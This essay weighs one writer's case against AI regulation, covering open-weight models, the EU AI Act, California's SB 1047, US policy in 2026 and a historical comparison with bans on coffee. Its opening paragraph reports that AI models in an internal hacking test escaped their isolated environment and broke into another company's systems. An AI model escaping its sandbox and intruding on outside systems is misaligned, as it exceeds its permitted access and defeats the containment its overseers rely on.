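Howard's argument is the best version of Jeffries's, but a recent incident undermines one of its premises. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A law that covered only uses by customers wouldn't have applied. Mishcon de Reya draws a different lesson, because the models were closed and OpenAI didn't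 identify the problem for around ten days. Meanwhile, the defenders were working with commercial models that restricted the skills they needed.

Ben Brooks, Stability AI's former policy chief, continued the argument about power in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025), warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". In a Lawfare discussion, he called for particular scrutiny of the view that developers should build powerful models but be very cautious about releasing their weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly contrasts free farmers with corporate serfs, but counts the loss of any gatekeeper against criminals as a real drawback.

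Harris suggested that governments could address the worry about power by paying for public computing facilities, where people without a large company's money could build strong models, and by stopping big companies from shutting rivals out of chips and cloud services. That would spread access without releasing weights. But users would depend on whoever ran the facilities, a kind of trust that Jeffries says never lasts.

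### The rules in Europe and California

Jeffries would accept stricter rules for self-driving cars, including a duty to explain more of how their systems work. He objects that the EU's AI Act put social media's recommendation algorithms in the same "high risk" category.

Jeffries was describing a draft of the EU's AI Act, and the comparison that annoyed him never became law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law of 2024 left them out. The Digital Services Act already makes those platforms assess the risks of their algorithms. The final AI Act also leaves self-driving cars mostly to the EU's vehicle safety rules.

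He also complained that the Act wasn't "properly supporting open source AI". The final version gave him most of what he wanted for small open models, but not for the largest ones. It exempts developers from some of the paperwork if they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

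In August 2024, Jeffries posted a thread on X against SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. They wouldn't have needed a license to release a model. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill wouldn't have covered it.

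Still, the bill could have made future open releases risky for developers by holding them responsible for some modified versions of their models. It doesn't fit Jeffries's theory of regulatory capture well, though, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic didn't fully endorse the amended bill but wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is close to Howard's argument for regulating uses. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

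### Open models in 2026

Jeffries warned in 2023 that his opponents would "make sure you never get to download a powerful model". Three years later, anyone can download one only months behind the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores on a common index of AI ability to find when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
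|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model, scoring 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A gap that short weakens the case for restricting closed models alone, because whatever they can do will soon be available without safeguards. It also leaves defenders only a few months to prepare.

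The Trump administration came close to a ban, though the motive was rivalry with China more than fear of extinction. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration might ban leading Chinese models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' makers. The administration backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley.

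Microsoft published an open letter on 24 July as part of that protest. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, including Google, OpenAI, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation. Jeffries had expected the biggest AI companies to lobby for the end of open models. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but the company was now asking Washington not to restrict open models. Signing a letter is easy, though, and OpenAI's best models remain closed.

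Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign. Critics accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's statement that the company had never advocated a ban, and that keeping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about terrorists. He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models would be exempt.

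Amodei also disputed the claim, which Jeffries shares, that wide access favours defenders. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a serious objection to the comparison with software, where a repair can reach millions of computers in days. Amodei presents the danger as something to test, and it is still unproven.

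Mishcon de Reya finds the suspicion of regulatory capture partly justified, because a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open source team. The firm thinks the right remedy is to exempt weaker models, but that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold by themselves.

Something like licensing has since arrived, and so far it has applied to closed models. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those employed by American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to both, and the department lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says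 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and calls the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, also describes the testing framework as licensing and calls it "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) uses the same label in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and points out that the government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. That secrecy supports Jeffries's distrust of licensing officials, even though the first companies affected were the ones he expected to benefit.

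Open models have so far avoided restrictions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly doesn't restrict them once their developers have released them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Jeffries's main fear was also that a few closed companies would dominate AI.

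Congress or a later administration could still change course, but its options would be limited. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and an American licence can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights. Amodei accepts that his tests would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part.

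## What does the history of coffee show about fears of AI?

On the last day of 2023, Jeffries wrote on X that coffee was a technology that had faced "massive backlash" and won. For hundreds of years, he wrote, kings and queens shut coffee houses because they saw them as "breeding grounds for revolution", and powerful men in the Islamic world condemned the drink as an intoxicant. Sellers of alcohol also fought it because it took their customers. Jeffries thought the moral objections were mostly cover for a fight over power and profit. In his account, coffee spread anyway, and people forgot that anyone had objected.

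He expected AI to go the same way, because every industry benefits from more intelligence and people who use AI will want to keep it. His stepmother was using it for help with her writing and for raffle ideas. A friend's five-year-old daughter made up stories with ChatGPT's voice. He wrote that "doomer predictions of the end times" would fade from people's minds as they used AI more. In a decade, he predicted, children who heard about the battle over AI would "wonder what all the fuss was about".

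Jeffries had posted a thread about technological progress in June, and other writers had already used the coffee story to make the same point. In a scholarly version, *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argues that economic interests often lie behind moral, health and environmental objections to new technologies, though he still calls those objections legitimate. The economist Art Carden ended his Forbes review of the book, which the free-market think tank FEE (2017) reprinted, by asking which of today's worries would puzzle our children.

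### What the rulers were afraid of

The thread is broadly right about the history of coffee. Sweden banned coffee imports five times between 1756 and 1817, and France required all its coffee to enter through Marseille, where it was easier to monopolize and tax. Brewers and wine merchants advised governments on how to regulate a drink that competed with theirs. According to Conversable Economist's *When Coffee Was the Newly Introduced Good Under Attack* (2019), people widely evaded the bans, which soon ended.

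The religious history of coffee is less one-sided than Jeffries presents it. Some Muslim opponents did call coffee a harmful innovation that Islam forbade, as the economist Timur Kuran explains in a passage quoted by Econlib (2010). But Jeffries mentions only fatwas (rulings by Islamic jurists) against coffee, while Carden notes that the fifteenth-century jurist Muhamad al-Dhabani issued several to keep it legal.

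England's attempted ban is the most useful case because the king gave his reasons. On 29 December 1675, Charles II issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, which ordered them all to close by 10 January. He complained that tradesmen wasted their working hours there and that customers spread "False, malicious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. He was afraid of the conversation, since he gave no medical or religious objection to coffee and also forbade the houses to serve tea, chocolate and sherbet.

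*London Coffe Houses* (Marshall, 2016) recounts that, after an uproar, the king put the deadline back to 24 June and never tried to close the coffee houses again. *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan, 2004) complicates the thread's story of failed resistance by showing that the coffee houses survived partly because the state was already licensing them. Since 1663, sellers had needed a licence from local magistrates, who gave one only to people who had paid the duty on their coffee. When royal agents harassed coffee-house keepers in 1672, 140 keepers signed a petition that relied on those licences. The crown also wanted the money. A minister had talked Charles out of an earlier ban in 1666 partly by pointing to the duty, and by 1685 coffee and similar drinks brought in over 4 percent of excise revenue. The ban of 1675 ended in a compromise that required keepers to stop customers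 from reading libels on the premises.

Licences protected coffee sellers from a ban, which is awkward for an opponent of licensing like Jeffries. But they also gave officials a way to punish critics, which could support his case. Cowan describes in the same article how Wiltshire magistrates closed a coffee house in Warminster in 1681 because its owner displayed seditious pamphlets. The following year, the king wanted London's coffee-house keepers to vote for his supporters if they expected to renew their licences.

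Within days, Mowshowitz gathered replies to the thread in *AI #45*. His favourite came from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as Davidad. Dalrymple argued that King Charles was "correct" that coffee houses let information flow in ways his enemies could exploit. He wrote that the Dutch did so in 1688 by persuading English lords to invite the invasion that put William of Orange on the throne.

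The evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. During England's war with the Dutch in the early 1670s, an official reported that pro-Dutch propaganda was circulating in coffee houses. That doesn't show that coffee houses brought down James II, Charles's brother and successor, more than a decade later. Coffee houses also had loyal uses. Parish councils met in them, and Ellis, in a commentary on *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, notes that government informers collected news there and spread the official version. Still, Charles is a poor example of someone who panicked over nothing. He had good reason to think that free political talk threatened his kind of monarchy, even though most people today are glad that it did.

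### What one false alarm proves

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 that even if the fear of coffee had been entirely foolish, nothing about AI would follow. He compared the thread's reasoning to concluding that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He then looked for a better argument in the coffee example. Perhaps Jeffries meant that most technologies turn out well, but people make the same argument by citing past fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps Jeffries meant that the world never ends when prophets say it will, but coffee's enemies hadn't predicted the end of the world. An example of a mistaken fear might teach humility, but only to someone completely certain of disaster, and few people are.

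Alexander saw more merit in the idea that coffee is a reminder of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But that argument requires evidence that false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored until too late, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. He also noticed his own side making the same mistake as people who cite coffee to show that superintelligence is safe. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but Rutherford's error doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

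Suppose 100 out of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and people raise an alarm about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the harmless ones. They would raise an alarm about 95 dangerous technologies and 810 harmless ones. A technology that caused alarm would then have a 95 in 905 chance of being dangerous, or about 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for technologies overall.

On these invented numbers, Jeffries would be right that an alarm is very weak evidence of danger. But the 810 false alarms don't make the next technology any safer. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if people worried more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. Changing the estimate much requires examining the technology itself. For example, a test might fail 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 20 percent of harmless ones. If it worked equally well on technologies that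 have caused alarm, one that failed would have about a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, and one that passed about a 3 percent chance.

One of Alexander's readers, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, suggested distrusting threats described by people who stand to gain if you believe them, a rule Jeffries might accept. It fits the brewers, who could lose a sale with every cup of coffee, and AI companies that ask for licensing rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It is a poor fit for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the technology they now warn about and don't sell a substitute for it. Another reader thought the Manhattan Project scientists, who warned about the bomb they had built, were a closer match.

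### Coffee or tobacco?

The conclusion of an argument from history depends on the cases chosen. Someone who looks at coffee and novels will conclude that critics fuss over nothing, while someone who looks at tobacco and leaded petrol will conclude that people notice dangers decades late. One reply that Mowshowitz collected cited Radithor, a radium drink sold as a tonic in the 1920s.

Popular histories of technology scares tend to favour coffee because writers choose products that lasted. The journalist Jason Feifer spent years reading old warnings and made a podcast about them, including an episode on coffee. In the Washington Post, Feifer (2018) concluded that the record of such warnings "is not strong", though he allowed that current fears might prove justified. But he and his collaborator had studied "innovations now taken for granted", which excludes any product that people abandoned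 because it poisoned them. Some warnings also look silly because people acted on them. Programmers spent years repairing the date bug that threatened computers in 2000, and so few failures followed that many people concluded there had never been a problem.

In October 2025, a blogger who writes as algon33 made a different objection to the list. He suggested checking what the critics in the standard examples had predicted. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory, and coffee houses did help to overturn the social order. He thinks television also damaged people's ability to read complex works, though he offers no evidence for that claim.

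Algon thinks the benefits were nearly always worth the losses, though he admits that our ancestors, with different values, might disagree. This defends new technology better than the coffee thread does, because it doesn't require every critic to have been a fool. It also shows where the comparison with AI fails. Societies gained a great deal in exchange for losing their reciters and hand weavers, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

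A sensible comparison between AI and past technologies would depend on what makes a technology dangerous. Coffee can't make plans, and a country that regrets importing it can stop. The same is true of radium and tobacco, yet they killed people. Nothing in the past closely resembles a machine that might outthink its makers, so past inventions can't settle how dangerous such a machine would be.

Bridges may be a more useful guide to policy than coffee, because the coffee thread offers only a ban or a triumph. *AI #45* includes a remark by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, that about a quarter of the bridges built in the late 1800s collapsed. Davidad added that Isambard Kingdom Brunel, perhaps the greatest engineer of his century, had fiercely opposed compulsory safety standards in the 1850s. Governments eventually imposed them, and engineers kept inventing new kinds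 of bridge.

### The price of saying no

Jeffries's best historical argument concerns technologies that failed to win acceptance. In his 2025 Freethink essay *Technophobia has a body count*, he argues that people notice the harm a new technology does but overlook the harm done by its absence. For example, a news story about the dangers of a new crop never mentions the children the crop would have saved from blindness.

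His example is Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to half a million children a year. A prototype existed in 1999, but no country approved commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021, and it reversed the approval three years later. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress* likewise blames activists for a delay of decades, during which millions of children suffered preventable blindness and death. Disappointing yields in field trials also delayed the crop, but activists still deserve much of the blame.

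Nuclear power is his other strong case. Nobody died in the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet it helped to stop American reactor building for decades while coal smoke kept killing people. But his numbers are too high. He credits American reactors with preventing 1.8 million deaths since 1971, but the 2013 study he relies on gives that figure for all reactors worldwide, and American ones generated only about a third of the power. He repeats the error when he reasons that doubling or tripling the American fleet would have saved another two to four million people. A corrected estimate would probably still be hundreds of thousands of lives.

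Regulators are prone to this mistake because people blame an official who approves a drug that kills, but few blame one who delays a drug that would have saved lives. Anyone proposing to restrict AI should therefore have to count the medicines and other benefits that would arrive late. This doesn't mean those benefits always outweigh the danger. The same essay concedes that people ignore slow harms such as smoking, the sort of case Alexander had used against the coffee thread.

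Jeffries responds only briefly to the objection that AI might be an exception. He writes that worried people say "This time is different" before every technological revolution, and that "Every time, it's a rerun." His examples are the printing press, photography and the fear that machines would take all the jobs. He lists only cases in which he thinks the worriers were wrong, so the list can't show that worriers are always wrong.

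The essay also undermines the coffee thread, in which resistance to a useful technology fails and people forget it ever happened. The essay says that "in way too many cases, the Luddites won". Juma's experience is closer to the essay. In an interview for TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*, he said that very few new technologies ever come into use. If public fear can stop nuclear power for forty years, AI's usefulness doesn't guarantee that the argument over it will fade.

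### Will children wonder what the fuss was about?

Jeffries gave his prediction ten years, until the end of 2033. Mowshowitz thought the prediction absurd even if AI carries no catastrophic risk and does enormous good. He argued that a technology that changes work, schooling and politics that much will still cause arguments after a decade. He agreed that people born long after AI has spread will find the debate strange, but added, "The question is more like whether those people will be humans."

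The prediction that children will simply use AI looks likely to hold, but the prediction that the fuss will die down looks wrong so far. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed that year, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one.

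All of the American increase came before Jeffries posted his thread, since the figure had already reached 52 percent in 2023. He expected worry to fade as more people used AI, but it hardly changed over the next two years, while the share of Americans who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled. Young adults, who use these systems most, were more likely than pensioners to tell Pew that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively. Pew's questions cover jobs, relationships and many other topics besides extinction, so they measure general worry about AI rather than belief in doom.

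Politicians haven't lost interest either. In 2026 American officials temporarily restricted two of Anthropic's models and considered banning Chinese ones, steps that would have seemed far-fetched when Jeffries wrote. Opinion could still turn in the seven years before the prediction falls due, particularly if AI produces cures that people see work in their own families.
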